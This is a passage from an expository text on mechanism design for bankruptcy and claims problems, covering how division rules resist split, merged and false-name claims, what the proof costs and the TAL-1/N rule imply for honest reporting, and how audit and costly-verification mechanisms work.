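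One of the two constrained rules divides the shortfall the way the other divides the estate. De Frutos proves that for any two rules related this way, one resists merging exactly when the other resists splitting.

A split might leave the splitter's total unchanged but shift money between bystanders, and a bystander who gained might pay the splitter for it. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2023), in *Remarks on solidarity in bankruptcy problems when agents merge or split*, found that for a wide range of rules, including all those in Young's family, any rule that prevents profitable splitting also prevents these shifts. Under the rules in Young's family, the bystanders all face the same $\lambda$, so a split cannot help one and harm another.

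Under the Talmud rule, creditors can gain by splitting their claims when the estate is less than half the total claims, and by merging them when it is more. De Frutos gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest creditor receives 125 for a single claim but 175 for two claims of 200. If the estate is 700, splitting no longer helps, but the two smallest creditors can raise their joint award from 166.7 to 200 by merging. Creditors who must register their claims before anyone knows what the assets will fetch may therefore not know which tactic to use.

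Juan Moreno-Ternero extended this result in 2007 to a family of rules with a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If the estate is smaller than $\theta C$, the rule multiplies every claim by $\theta$ and applies constrained equal awards. If the estate is larger, everyone receives a fraction $\theta$ of their claim, and the rule divides the remainder by applying constrained equal losses to the unpaid parts of the claims. The rule is constrained equal awards when $\theta$ is 1, constrained equal losses when it is 0, and the Talmud rule when it is one half. According to Zumer and colleagues' summary, a rule in this family resists merging when $E/C$ is below $\theta$ and splitting when it is above. For Ann and Ben, $E/C$ is five sixths. Setting $\theta$ to exactly five sixths would block both tactics, but everyone would then receive five sixths of their claim, which is the proportional division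 again.

A designer who needs to prevent only one tactic has more rules to choose from. De Frutos mentions income tax, where a couple may be able to file jointly but a single taxpayer cannot file as two people. In that case, the rule only needs to resist merging.

### Payments per head

If the number of claimants is fixed and they can only shift claims among themselves, more rules besides the proportional rule resist manipulation. Ju and colleagues show that with at least three claimants, and under their weak limit on how much awards can vary, a reallocation-proof rule must give each party an amount that doesn't depend on its own claim, plus an amount proportional to its claim. The first amount may depend on who the party is, the estate and the total claims. Equal division is the extreme case in which the first amount is the whole award.

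Suppose a rule divides half of the estate equally and half in proportion to claims, so that Ann receives 41.7 and Ben 58.3. Ben gains nothing by shifting part of his claim to someone already in the division. But if he splits his claim between himself and a new claimant, he receives two of the three equal shares of the first half, and his total rises to 66.7.

A payment per head is therefore safe only where nobody can add claimants. It is safe among countries dividing a carbon budget, which can hardly invent another country, but not among customers of an online service, who can open more accounts. To rule out splitting and merging as well, Ju and colleagues need only two more conditions: a party with no claim receives nothing, and its presence does not affect anyone else's award. Together these conditions eliminate the payment per head.

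### Invented claims under invented names

All these theorems assume that the total of the claims stays the same. Ben's fictitious creditor with a claim of 40 raises it from 120 to 160, and under the proportional rule he gains exactly as much as if he had raised his own claim to 120. In general, inventing an amount $d$ brings party $i$

$$\frac{c_i + d}{C + d}\,E$$

however many names it uses. An investigator who can verify the debts therefore does not need to know who is behind each claimant. Under the other rules, the names can matter too. The table shows Ben's total award for different ways of filing, while Ann honestly claims 40.

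| Rule | One claim of 80 (honest) | Two claims of 40 | One claim of 120 | Claims of 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66.7 | 66.7 | 75 | 75 |
| Constrained equal awards | 60 | 66.7 | 60 | 66.7 |
| Constrained equal losses | 70 | 66.7 | 90 | 80 |
| Talmud | 70 | 66.7 | 80 | 80 |

Constrained equal awards never pays Ben more than 60 for a single claim, however large, but he can get more by adding a second name. With ten names claiming 40 each, he would collect 90.9. Constrained equal losses gives him less if he splits a real claim, but he can gain by inventing a larger claim under his own name. A rule that is less sensitive to the size of large claims tends to be more sensitive to the number of claimants.

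Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied the same weakness in internet auctions in 2004. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if each participant does best by using one name and reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. They tested the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Honest bidding is the best policy in that auction if everyone has only one name.

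A bidder who can use several names may gain by bidding dishonestly. If a seller offers two plots of land, a developer would pay 100 for the pair, and a rival values the pair at only 80, the rival loses by bidding honestly. But it could pose as two bidders who each offer 80 for a different plot, and together they would outbid the developer. Each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Without one of the false bidders, the best outcome for the others would be worth 100; with both present, the others get 80, so each false bidder pays 20. The rival pays 40 in total for land it values at 80, and the developer, who values the land more, gets nothing. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no auction for combinations of goods can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to those who value them most.

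In claims problems, no rule that pays out the whole estate and treats equal claims equally can resist invented claimants unless somebody checks the claims or the names. If Ann and Ben each claim 100, and Ben invents a third claimant who also claims 100, any such rule raises Ben's share from a half to two thirds.

The designer could give up paying out the whole estate. Let $g(n)$ be what each party receives when $n$ parties all claim 100. To remove the gain from one extra name, the rule must satisfy

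$$2\,g(n+1) \le g(n)$$

so each new claimant must at least halve everyone's award. Two claimants can receive 50 each, three at most 25 each, and four at most 12.5 each. With ten honest claimants, the rule could pay out less than 2 percent of the estate. The cure would be far worse for them than most frauds.

### Splitting off debts

A party that also owes money has another reason to create a new identity. Csóka and Herings (2021), in *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Rule in Financial Networks*, study firms that have claims on one another, so what one firm can pay depends on what it collects from the others.

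In one example, a firm has assets of 12, collects a debt of 6 from another firm, and owes 12 to each of two creditors. Under the proportional rule, it pays them 9 each and has nothing left. If it first sets up a second firm and transfers to it half of the assets and everything it owes, the new firm can pay the creditors only 3 each. The old firm then owes nothing and keeps 12, which is the other half of its assets plus the 6 it collects.

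No rule can resist every split and merger while also meeting three conditions that Csóka and Herings assume: no firm pays more than it owes, none ends up below zero, and none defaults while it still has money. After the split, these conditions force the new firm to pay out its 6 and the old one to pay nothing. For the split to make no difference, the original firm would also have had to pay only 6 in total. But it would then have defaulted with 12 in hand, which the third condition forbids.

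The proportional rule does resist splits into identical parts, each with the same share of the assets, claims and debts. Csóka and Herings compare such a split to the divorce of a couple who own everything jointly. The proportional rule is the only one that meets the three conditions, resists these splits, ensures that small changes in the network have small effects, and makes a debtor pay equal amounts on equal debts. It also resists uneven splits if all the resulting firms remain solvent. Csóka and Herings note that the law bans abusive splits, since a borrower facing insolvency may not do anything that endangers payments to its lenders.

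### Agents that can be copied

Someone who wants a second claimant in a bankruptcy has to set up a company or find an accomplice, who may ask for a share or keep the money. The operator of a software agent can start another copy and give it a new account. The copy can follow the same instructions and send its award straight to the operator, with no side payment. Under a rule that counts claimants, an identity is then easier to fake than a debt that needs a document or a counterparty's confirmation.

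A small fee for each identity may only turn the fraud into waste. Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 hours of computing time, worth 1 each, equally among all the agents that request it. If Ann runs $a$ agents and Ben runs $b$, at a cost of $s$ per agent, Ben's net gain is

$$\frac{b}{a + b} \cdot 100 - s\,b$$

and Ann's is similar. In equilibrium, both run $100/(4s)$ agents if that number is whole. At a fee of 1 they run 25 agents each, and at a fee of 5 they run five each. In both cases each of them receives half of the computing time, as they would have with one agent each, and spends 25 to get it. The fee stops the copying only when it exceeds 16.7, the value of a second agent when the other party has one. If it also applies to the first agent, honest parties lose a third of their 50 hours' worth.

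The alternative is to require proof that each claimant is a distinct person or entity. A cryptographic key is not enough, because it can show that a message comes from the same account as before, but one operator can hold thousands of keys. John Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" for this use of multiple identities in a 2002 paper. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for participants, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

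The rule should count agents as one claimant if the same person or organisation ultimately receives their awards. Comparing the agents' software would not settle this, because Ben may send two entirely different models that both work for him, and Ann and Ben may use copies of the same model to represent separate, real claims. A claimant's identity also has to persist, since an operator who can abandon an agent along with its debts can do what the firm did in Csóka and Herings's example.

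Even perfect proof of this kind would leave some gaps. Ben could pay nine acquaintances to send their own agents and give him most of what they receive. They are nine real people, and each is the recipient on paper. But they might keep the money, a risk he would not face with his own copies.

How much proof of identity a platform needs depends on the division rule and on what else it can verify. If it can check debts but not owners, it can use the proportional rule, since a new name without a new debt receives nothing. Under constrained equal awards, checking debts is not enough, because Ben can still divide a genuine debt of 80 among several agents. If the platform can check owners but not debts, it can stop extra identities by giving each owner an equal share, but Ann and Ben then receive 50 each whatever they are owed.

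## How costly must a false claim be, and how cheap a true one?

Courts usually demand proof of a debt and punish fraud. This makes it expensive to invent a debt, but providing proof also costs honest creditors money. If it costs too much, they may claim less than the debtor owes them.

Zumer and colleagues ask how costly a false claim must be, and how costly a true one can be, for everyone to tell the truth, and how the answer depends on the division rule. Their paper is a preprint dated November 2026, so other economists have had little time to check it, though its main results rest on fairly short arguments.

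### Two prices

Let $t_i$ be party $i$'s entitlement. A claim $c_i$ has a true part, up to $t_i$, and may have a false part beyond it. Each unit of the true part costs $p^T$ to prove, and each unit of the false part costs $p^F$, which is at least as high. (The false rate includes expected fines, though the model does not ask whom the court should audit.) After costs, the party keeps

$$x_i - p^T \min(c_i, t_i) - p^F \max(0, c_i - t_i)$$

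If $p^T$ is 0.3 and $p^F$ is 0.6, Ann spends 12 to prove the 40 the trader owed her, and another 0.6 for every unit she invents. The court rejects any claim larger than the estate, and the true entitlements add up to more than the estate.

If Ann adds one false unit to her claim, she receives the marginal gain but bears a cost of $p^F$. If she leaves out one true unit, she loses the marginal gain but saves $p^T$. People are therefore tempted to invent claims when the marginal gain is high and to leave out real ones when it is low.

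The court has to set its rates before it knows who is telling the truth, so Zumer and colleagues require honesty to be a best response in every possible case, with any estate and any claims up to the size of the estate. Let $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest marginal gains that a party can face under the rule in any of these cases. Honesty is always a best response exactly when

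$$p^T \le g_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad p^F \ge g_{\max}$$

To see that these conditions are enough, suppose a party adds $d$ false units. Its award rises by at most $g_{\max}\,d$, while its costs rise by $p^F d$, so it can't come out ahead. If it leaves out $d$ true units, it loses at least $g_{\min}\,d$ and saves only $p^T d$. (It might leave out so much that the estate can pay all the claims in full. Every further unit it leaves out then costs it a whole unit of award, which makes matters worse.)

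The conditions are also necessary. If $p^F$ is below $g_{\max}$, a party's marginal gain is larger than $p^F$ in some case. If the claims in that case are the true entitlements, the party gains by exaggerating slightly. Similarly, if $p^T$ is above $g_{\min}$, a party can gain by leaving out true units.

### Ann and Ben with costs

Under the contested garment rule, Ann and Ben each have a marginal gain of one half at every possible claim. If Ann raises her claim from 40 to 100, the additional 60 is false and gains her 30. At $p^F = 0.4$ the lie costs 24, so her net gain is 6. At $p^F = 0.6$ it costs 36, so she loses 6. Smaller lies have the same ratio of gain to cost, so she either claims the full 100 or tells the truth.

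Proving a true claim can also cost too much under this rule. If $p^T$ were 0.6 and $p^F$ were higher still, Ben would save 12 by claiming 60 instead of 80, and his award would fall by only 10. He would stop at 60, because the two claims then add up to exactly 100, and each further unit he cut would save him 0.6 but reduce his award by 1. The court would see an estate that covers both claims, although it is 20 short of the true total.

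The proportional rule gives Ann a marginal gain of 0.56 when both are honest, and Ben only 0.28. If $p^F = 0.4$, Ann inflates her claim until her marginal gain has fallen to 0.4:

$$\frac{100 \cdot 80}{(c + 80)^2} = 0.4, \quad \text{so } c \approx 61.4$$

If $p^T = 0.3$, Ben does the reverse. Against an honest Ann, the last units of his claim bring him less than they cost to prove, so he cuts his claim until his marginal gain has risen to 0.3:

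$$\frac{100 \cdot 40}{(c + 40)^2} = 0.3, \quad \text{so } c \approx 75.5$$

The cut leaves Ben only about 0.05 better off, and it stops being worthwhile once Ann lies. When she claims 61.4, his marginal gain at 80 is 0.31, and he proves the whole debt. In equilibrium, then, Ann inflates her claim and Ben is honest. Her lie raises her award by 10.1 and costs her 8.6, so she ends up 1.5 richer and Ben 10.1 poorer.

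Under constrained equal awards, if Ann is honest, Ben receives 60 whether he claims 60 or 80, so he has no reason to pay to claim the last 20. Ann gains a full unit for each unit she adds to her claim, until it reaches 50. They both end up claiming 50, so Ann has invented 10 and Ben has given up 30 that he is really owed.

The table shows the equilibrium claims and awards (Ann/Ben, before costs) when $p^T$ is 0.3.

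| Rule | Claims at $p^F = 0.4$ | Awards | Claims at $p^F = 0.6$ | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 61.4 / 80 | 43.4 / 56.6 | 40 / 75.5 | 34.6 / 65.4 |
| Constrained equal awards | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Contested garment | 100 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 80 | 30 / 70 |

The contested garment rule does best when the cost of a false unit, $p^F$, is 0.6 and badly when it is 0.4. If $p^F$ is below one half, both parties lie as much as they can under this rule. At 0.4, they spend 68 of the 100 on supporting their claims, compared with 44.6 under the proportional rule. A court that is confident of keeping $p^F$ above one half should prefer the contested garment rule, but one that might not manage this has a reason to choose the proportional rule.

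### Why the proportional rule fails in some cases

At $p^F = 0.6$, the proportional rule comes close to an honest result for Ann and Ben, but it does much worse in other cases. If one party claims 100 and the other claims 1, the large claimant's marginal gain is less than 0.01, so the large claimant will leave something out if proof costs even 1 percent of the claim. If one party claims 2 and the other claims 99, the small claimant's marginal gain is 0.97, so a false unit would have to cost nearly a full unit to deter the small claimant from adding it.

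In more extreme cases, the marginal gain can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The proportional rule can therefore guarantee honesty only if honest proof is free and $p^F$ is at least 1. The same conditions apply to constrained equal awards, because a party's marginal gain under that rule is always 0 or 1.

With two parties, constrained equal losses again gives the contested garment awards, but with three or more it can pay a small claimant nothing. That claimant would gain nothing by proving its debt, so this rule also requires proof to be free.

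### What no rule can improve on

For two claimants, no rule allows a wider range of costs than the contested garment rule. Zumer and colleagues prove this as part of a result about $N$ claimants, which covers rules that pay out the whole estate when it is too small to meet every claim, never pay anyone more than they claim, and have no sudden jumps in the awards.

Take three claimants and an estate of 100:

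1. Suppose all three claim 100. The average award is 33.3. A party that claimed nothing would have received nothing, so on average each of the 100 units it claims brings one third. The smallest marginal gain cannot be above this average, so $g_{\min}$ is at most 1/3.
2. Suppose instead that all three claim 50. The average award is still 33.3, but now only 50 units of claim bring it in, or two thirds per unit. The largest marginal gain cannot be below the average, so $g_{\max}$ is at least 2/3.

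With $N$ claimants, the same steps use claims of $E$ and $E/(N-1)$. (Any $N - 1$ claims of $E/(N-1)$ already use up the estate, so the last party faces a shortage from its first unit.) A rule can therefore guarantee honesty only if

$$p^T \le \frac{1}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad p^F \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

For two claimants, both bounds are one half, and only a rule with a constant marginal gain of one half can reach them. This must be the contested garment rule. Suppose Ben claims 80. If Ann claims 20, she gets all of it. Each further unit she claims must add exactly one half to her share, so she gets 30 if she claims 40.

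With three or more claimants, every rule's smallest marginal gain is at most 1/3 and its largest is at least 2/3, so a false unit of a claim must always cost more than a true one.

### The TAL family and TAL-1/N

The rule that reaches both bounds for any number of claimants comes from the TAL family, which Villar and Moreno Ternero (2001) introduced in *The TAL-Family of Rules for Bankruptcy Problems*. Each rule in the family has a parameter $\theta$, and Moreno-Ternero studied the rules' resistance to splitting and merging in 2007. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) explains that each claimant gets at most a fraction $\theta$ of their claim if the estate is smaller than $\theta C$, and at least that fraction if it is larger.

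TAL-1/N is the member of this family with $\theta = 1/N$. If no claim exceeds the estate, $C$ is at most $NE$, so $\theta C$ is never larger than $E$. Each party therefore receives at least $1/N$ of its claim:

$$x_i = \max\left(\frac{c_i}{N},\ c_i - \beta\right)$$

As under constrained equal losses, $\beta$ is the common shortfall that makes the awards add up to the estate, but here nobody's award can fall below $c_i/N$. For two parties, the rule gives the contested garment awards.

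Suppose three creditors claim 15, 90 and 90 from an estate of 100, and proving a claim costs 0.2 per unit. Under constrained equal losses, they receive 0, 50 and 50, so the small creditor would spend 3 to prove its claim and receive nothing. Under constrained equal awards, they receive 15, 42.5 and 42.5, and neither large creditor would gain by proving more than 42.5. Under TAL-1/3, they receive 5, 47.5 and 47.5. Each creditor then has a reason to prove its whole claim, because each unit proved brings the small creditor a third of a unit and each large creditor half a unit, both more than the 0.2 it costs to prove.

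Every marginal gain under TAL-1/N lies within the bounds. A party at the floor gains $1/N$ for each unit it adds to its claim. If $k$ parties are above the floor and one of them adds a unit, the common loss $\beta$ rises by $1/k$, so that party gains $1 - 1/k$. Since $k$ is at most $N$, and at least 2 except in borderline cases where a claim equals the whole estate, this gain is between $1/2$ and $1 - 1/N$.

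Zumer and colleagues call a rule optimal if it guarantees honesty at every pair of rates where any other rule does. TAL-1/N is optimal. No other value of $\theta$ gives an optimal rule when there are three or more claimants, but a rule outside the family might be optimal.

The Talmud rule, for which $\theta$ is one half, fails with three claimants. If all three claim 100 on an estate of 100, each receives 33.3. If one of them cuts its claim to 70, it still receives 33.3 and saves the cost of proving the other 30.

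| Rule | Smallest marginal gain | Largest marginal gain | Rates that guarantee honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 | $p^T = 0$, $p^F \ge 1$ |
| Constrained equal awards | 0 | 1 | $p^T = 0$, $p^F \ge 1$ |
| Constrained equal losses (three or more) | 0 | $1 - 1/N$ | $p^T = 0$, $p^F \ge 1 - 1/N$ |
| Contested garment (two) | 1/2 | 1/2 | $p^T \le 1/2$, $p^F \ge 1/2$ |
| TAL-1/N | $1/N$ | $1 - 1/N$ | $p^T \le 1/N$, $p^F \ge 1 - 1/N$ |

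These rates make honesty a best response, but other claims may do equally well. For example, when proof is free, Ben does as well under constrained equal awards by claiming 60 as by claiming his full 80. TAL-1/N makes the truth strictly better than any other claim when $p^T$ is below $1/N$ and $p^F$ is above $1 - 1/N$.

The parties might prefer a different $\theta$, since large claimants do better when $\theta$ is low and small claimants do better when it is high. In *A strategic approach to bankruptcy problems based on the TAL family*, Bouwhuis, Borm and Hendrickx (2024) let each claimant name a value of $\theta$ and then apply the average. According to Zumer and colleagues, two claimants always end up with the contested garment awards in equilibrium, so they arrive at the best rule for honesty without aiming for it.

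### What happens as the number of claimants grows

Both bounds become stricter as the number of claimants grows. With ten claimants, proof may cost at most 10 percent of a claim, and a false unit must cost at least 0.9. With a hundred, the limits are 1 percent and 0.99, so a false unit must cost at least 99 times as much as a true one. In general, with $N$ claimants, a false unit must cost at least $N - 1$ times as much.

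Courts may find such a ratio hard to achieve, because stricter evidence requirements usually make honest proof more expensive too. Zumer and colleagues model this by making $p^T$ depend on $p^F$. If a true unit always costs half as much to prove as a false one, TAL-1/N can guarantee honesty for three claimants, with rates of exactly 1/3 for true units and 2/3 for false ones, but no rule can guarantee it for four.

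The upper limit on $p^T$ comes from a case in which every party claims the entire estate, and a bankruptcy with a hundred small creditors looks nothing like this. Suppose the estate is 100 and the court can rule out any claim above 5. If all hundred creditors claim 5, each unit of claim brings 0.2 on average, so the upper limit on $p^T$ rises from 0.01 to 0.2. The lower limit on $p^F$ stays at 0.99, because it comes from a case in which each creditor claims only about 1 percent of the estate. The proportional rule now also does well. Its smallest marginal gain is

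$$\frac{100 \cdot 495}{500^2} = 0.198$$

so it guarantees honesty if $p^T$ is at most 0.198 and $p^F$ is at least 1, while no rule could do better than 0.2 and 0.99. The proportional rule fails at every positive cost of proof only if one party's claim can dwarf all the others. That can easily happen when two people divide an inheritance, but the proportional rule is a reasonable choice where all the claims are small.

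### What honesty costs

Even when nobody lies, honest parties still pay to prove their claims. Zumer and colleagues measure welfare as the total that the parties keep after costs. If everyone is honest, this total is

$$W = E - p^T\,(t_1 + \dots + t_N)$$

To leave the parties as much as possible in total, the court wants the lowest $p^T$ it can get. If $p^T$ rises with $p^F$, the court should therefore set $p^F$ no higher than honesty requires. No rule can guarantee honesty with $p^F$ below $1 - 1/N$. TAL-1/N guarantees it at exactly $1 - 1/N$, provided that $p^T$ is then no more than $1/N$, and so leaves the parties at least as much in total as any other rule that guarantees honesty.

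The amount lost can still be large. Suppose a true unit costs half as much to prove as a false one, and the court divides Ann and Ben's 100 by the contested garment rule. The lowest rates that deter false claims are $p^F = 0.5$ and $p^T = 0.25$. Ann receives 30 and spends 10, and Ben receives 70 and spends 20, so they keep 20 and 50.

If the court had let both of them claim 100 without proof, each would have received 50. Under the honest system, Ben ends up with the same amount and Ann with 30 less. Ben gains from that system only if $p^T$ is below 0.25. If the trader had owed each of them 100 and proof cost one half per unit, they would spend the entire estate on proof.

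Lying that costs nothing is ideal by this measure of welfare, because the parties share the whole 100. The theorem compares TAL-1/N only with other rules that guarantee honesty. The cost of proof can be worth paying only if someone values an accurate division for its own sake or for its effect on future lending.

### Where the assumptions matter

**Costs that are not proportional to the claim.** Suppose it costs Ann $f^2/100$ to invent $f$ units, perhaps because large fabrications are easier to detect. Under the contested garment rule, she invents 25 units, which gains her 12.5 and costs her 6.25. If the cost rose more steeply, she would invent fewer units, but still some, because the first false unit costs almost nothing.

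A fixed penalty has the opposite effect, deterring small lies but not large ones. If any false claim costs 20, Ann gains nothing from a small lie, but inventing 60 still brings her 30. Fixed filing fees don't affect how much a party claims once it files, though they can keep small creditors from filing.

Zumer and colleagues mention that their model also leaves out contingency fees, where the lawyer takes a share of the award. If the lawyer takes 30 percent and honest proof has no other costs, Ben keeps 70 percent of anything that a larger claim adds to his award, so he never gains by leaving out part of the debt, even under the proportional rule. Under the contested garment rule, the fee also reduces Ann's gain from a false unit from 0.5 to 0.35.

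**An estate that might be large enough.** Suppose the trader had owed Ben only 40. Honest claims would then add up to 80, and Ann could claim 60 and receive 60 under any rule that pays claims in full when it can. At $p^F = 0.6$, her 20 invented units would cost her 12. Only a rate of at least 1 would deter her under any such rule, which is why the model excludes such cases. But creditors often have to file before anyone knows what the assets will fetch. If Ann thinks there is one chance in five that the estate will cover everything, her expected marginal gain under the contested garment rule is 0.6, so a rate of 0.5, which was just high enough before, no longer deters her.

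**Debts larger than the estate.** The cap on claims suits two people who dispute a single object, since neither can own more than all of it, but creditors can easily have lent more than the estate is worth. If the estate is worth 100, a creditor who is owed 300 gains nothing under the contested garment rule by proving more than 100. But a creditor who is owed only 100 then receives just as much. When an estate can pay only a small part of its debts, the cap may erase most of the differences between large creditors.

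The model assumes that Ann knows exactly where her true claim ends. Suppose instead that she thinks the court is equally likely to treat the last 10 of her 40 units as true or false. If $p^T$ is 0.3 and $p^F$ is 0.8, each of those units costs her 0.55 on average and brings her 0.5 under the contested garment rule, so she leaves them out even if the debt is real. High penalties for false claims can therefore also discourage true ones that are hard to prove.

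At $p^T = 0.25$, Ann and Ben could collude by claiming only 30 and 70, the amounts they would have received anyway under the contested garment rule. They would save 5 between them, and nobody would lose. The agreement would have to be binding, because Ann could otherwise return to her honest claim of 40, gain 5 and pay only 2.5 for the extra proof. The model leaves out this kind of collusion, which is simply an out-of-court settlement, but it also leaves out harmful kinds, such as inventing claimants. A single fictitious creditor turns TAL-1/2 into TAL-1/3, and rates that guarantee honest claims with two claimants may not do so with three.

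## How can claims be checked, and how much checking is worth its cost?

Zumer and colleagues take the cost of a false unit, $p^F$, as given. A court that imposes this cost through audits has to decide how many claims to examine and which ones, because every audit costs money.

### Random audits

Let $G$ be what a lie brings if nobody discovers it, and let $P$ be what discovery costs the liar, including the loss of $G$. If the court audits each claim with probability $q$ and an audit always reveals the truth, lying does not pay when

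$$qP \ge G$$

Under the contested garment rule, Ann's false claim of 100 raises her award from 30 to 60, so $G$ is 30. If the court cancels this gain and fines her another 60, $P$ is 90 and the court needs to audit one claim in three. If the fine is 270, one in ten is enough. Gary Becker likewise argued in 1968 that a large enough fine for crime can replace almost all policing.

The argument fails when the court can't collect the fine. If the court can take only Ann's award of 60, $P$ is 60 and it must audit half the claims. In general, if honesty would bring a party $x$ and the lie brings $y$, the court must audit with a probability of at least $1 - x/y$. Someone who is owed nothing loses nothing by lying, so the court would have to audit every claim such a person might file.

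Audit errors also penalize honest claimants. Suppose an audit clears 20 percent of false claims and condemns 10 percent of true ones, and a wrongly condemned party also loses $P$. Lying then raises the chance that an audit condemns Ann from 10 to 80 percent, so the condition becomes $0.7\,qP \ge G$, and $qP$ must be at least 42.9. An honest Ann loses a tenth of that on average, or 4.3 of her 30. If the court fined more and audited less, wrongful fines would be rarer but larger, and her average loss would not fall, because it depends only on the product $qP$.

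The court also has to keep auditing even when the audits find nothing. If the audit rate is high enough, nobody lies, and every audit looks like a waste. Suppose an audit costs the other creditors 10, and exposing a lie returns 60 to them. If they decide case by case, they will pay for an audit only when they think the chance of a lie is at least one in six. So some lying will continue unless the auditor can commit to an audit rate in advance.

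### Checking the reports that are tempting to make

An auditor can save money by concentrating on the reports that a liar would choose. In 1979, Robert Townsend showed how this works for loans. A borrower knows what a project has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the contract requires a payment of 50 and the borrower pays it, the lender does not inspect. If the borrower reports having too little to pay, the lender inspects and takes whatever there is. This is an ordinary debt contract, in which bankruptcy serves as the inspection. A borrower who has earned 70 gains nothing by reporting 30, because the lender would inspect and take the full 70.

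In a 1987 paper, Kim Border and Joel Sobel studied a tax collector who can audit people at random. In the best schemes they found, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited, and anyone found honest in an audit gets some money back.

Borrowers and taxpayers want to look poor, while claimants want to look as if they are owed a lot, so a court should audit large claims more often than small ones. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) worked out how much more often. Their main example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat require that telling the truth be each person's best choice whatever the others do, that no honest person receive less than they deserve, and that no penalty leave anyone with less than $-\xi$.

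Their mechanism has a cutoff $\gamma$. Everyone who reports $\gamma$ or less receives $\gamma$ without a check. Someone who reports a larger amount $r$ faces an audit with probability

$$q(r) = \frac{r - \gamma}{r + \xi}$$

Honest people above the cutoff receive what they report, and a liar caught by an audit ends up with $-\xi$. Suppose the cutoff is 20 and the worst penalty is to receive nothing, so $\xi = 0$. The authority then audits a report of 40 with probability 1/2 and a report of 100 with probability 4/5. A liar who makes either report receives 20 on average, which everyone can get without lying. If the authority can also fine liars 100, the audit probabilities fall to 1/7 and 2/5.

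A higher cutoff means fewer audits but more overpayment. Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism meeting their requirements can beat this family on both counts. They estimate that if cheats forfeited their whole income, the United States could have collected the correct tax in 2013 by auditing 30 percent of taxpayers. With the tax rate capped at 25 percent, it could have audited only 14.6 percent, losing an average of 0.3 percentage points of tax. But this average weights all taxpayers equally, and the people who would have benefited from the cap had the highest incomes, so the share of revenue lost would have been larger.

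When audits are unreliable, punishing liars means sometimes punishing honest people. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest people receive at least what they deserve on average, and they let the payment vary with the audit result instead of depending on a verdict of guilt. In their simplest version, on a scale of 0 to 100, a report of 40 leads to an audit 40 percent of the time. Without an audit, the person receives 65. With one, they receive 75 less than twice the measured score, which is 5 on average if the report is true. An honest person who deserves 40 thus gets 41 on average, but would get 40 by claiming 50 and 5 by claiming 100. The drawback is that someone who deserves nothing receives 25.

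These mechanisms work better for a teacher, who can give everyone a good grade, than for a court, which has only one estate to divide. An estate of 100 cannot guarantee 20 to each of ten claimants, and a guaranteed payment also encourages people to invent claimants.

The division rule also affects how much a court needs to check. Under constrained equal awards, the last 20 units of Ben's claim don't affect the division if Ann's claim of 40 is true, so the court need only check Ann's claim and whether Ben is owed at least 60. Under the proportional rule, every unit owed to either of them affects the division.

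### One prize and several claimants

Sometimes the parties compete for something that can't be divided, such as a grant or the site of a new hospital. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best mechanism for a principal who wants to give such a prize to the most deserving party, can check claims at a cost, and cannot use payments.

The principal names one party as the favourite and sets a threshold. If every other party's report, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the principal gives the favourite the prize and checks nobody. Otherwise, the principal checks the party whose report minus checking cost is highest, and gives that party the prize if the report is true.

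Suppose Ann and Ben compete for a grant. The value of each project is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. Ann is the favourite. If Ben reports $b$, giving Ann the grant unchecked is worth 50 on average. Checking the higher of the two reports is worth

$$50 + \frac{b^2}{200} - 8$$

The two are equal at $b = 40$, so the funder checks only if Ben reports more than 40. This rule gives the funder 60.8 on average, compared with 58.7 for always checking the higher report and 50 for never checking.

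Neither Ann nor Ben can gain by lying. If Ben's project is worth 30, he can get above the threshold of 40 only with a false report, and he could win only after a check that exposed it. If Ben reports 40 or less, Ann gets the grant whatever she says, and if he reports more, she can win only after a check.

The mechanism gives parties a reason to make themselves hard to check, because the principal prefers to favour a party who is expensive to check. If Ben keeps such poor records that checking him costs 18 instead of 8, he becomes the favourite, and his chance of winning rises from 42 to 58 percent. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this incentive can leave the principal worse off. A funder could reduce it by making applicants pay for the extra work their own records cause.

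The calculation also requires the funder to know how likely each value is. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) considers a principal who knows only the range of each party's value and judges mechanisms by their worst case. No mechanism then does better in the worst case than checking no one and giving the prize to the party whose lowest possible value is highest. Some favoured-agent mechanisms do equally well in the worst case.

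In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, a liar loses the whole prize. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the case where the principal learns the truth only after awarding the prize and can destroy only a fraction $c$ of its value to the winner. For instance, a college can withdraw only the part of a scholarship that the student hasn't yet spent.

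If the college chooses the applicant with the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum. A weak applicant would almost never win by being honest, so exaggerating is better even if the college later cuts the scholarship short. Once weak applicants exaggerate, average ones have to do the same, and then so do strong ones, so the college ends up choosing at random.

To prevent this, the college must give even the weakest applicants at least $1 - c$ times the strongest applicants' chance of winning. Suppose $c$ is 0.4 and half of 100 applicants are above some bar. The college can shortlist all 50 who say they are above it and a random 30 of the others, and draw the winner by lot. An honest applicant below the bar has a 0.75 percent chance of winning. Lying would raise the chance to about 1.25 percent, but the scholarship would then be worth only 60 percent as much, so the applicant gains nothing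 by lying. The winner is above the bar 62.5 percent of the time, only a little better than the 50 percent in a pure lottery.

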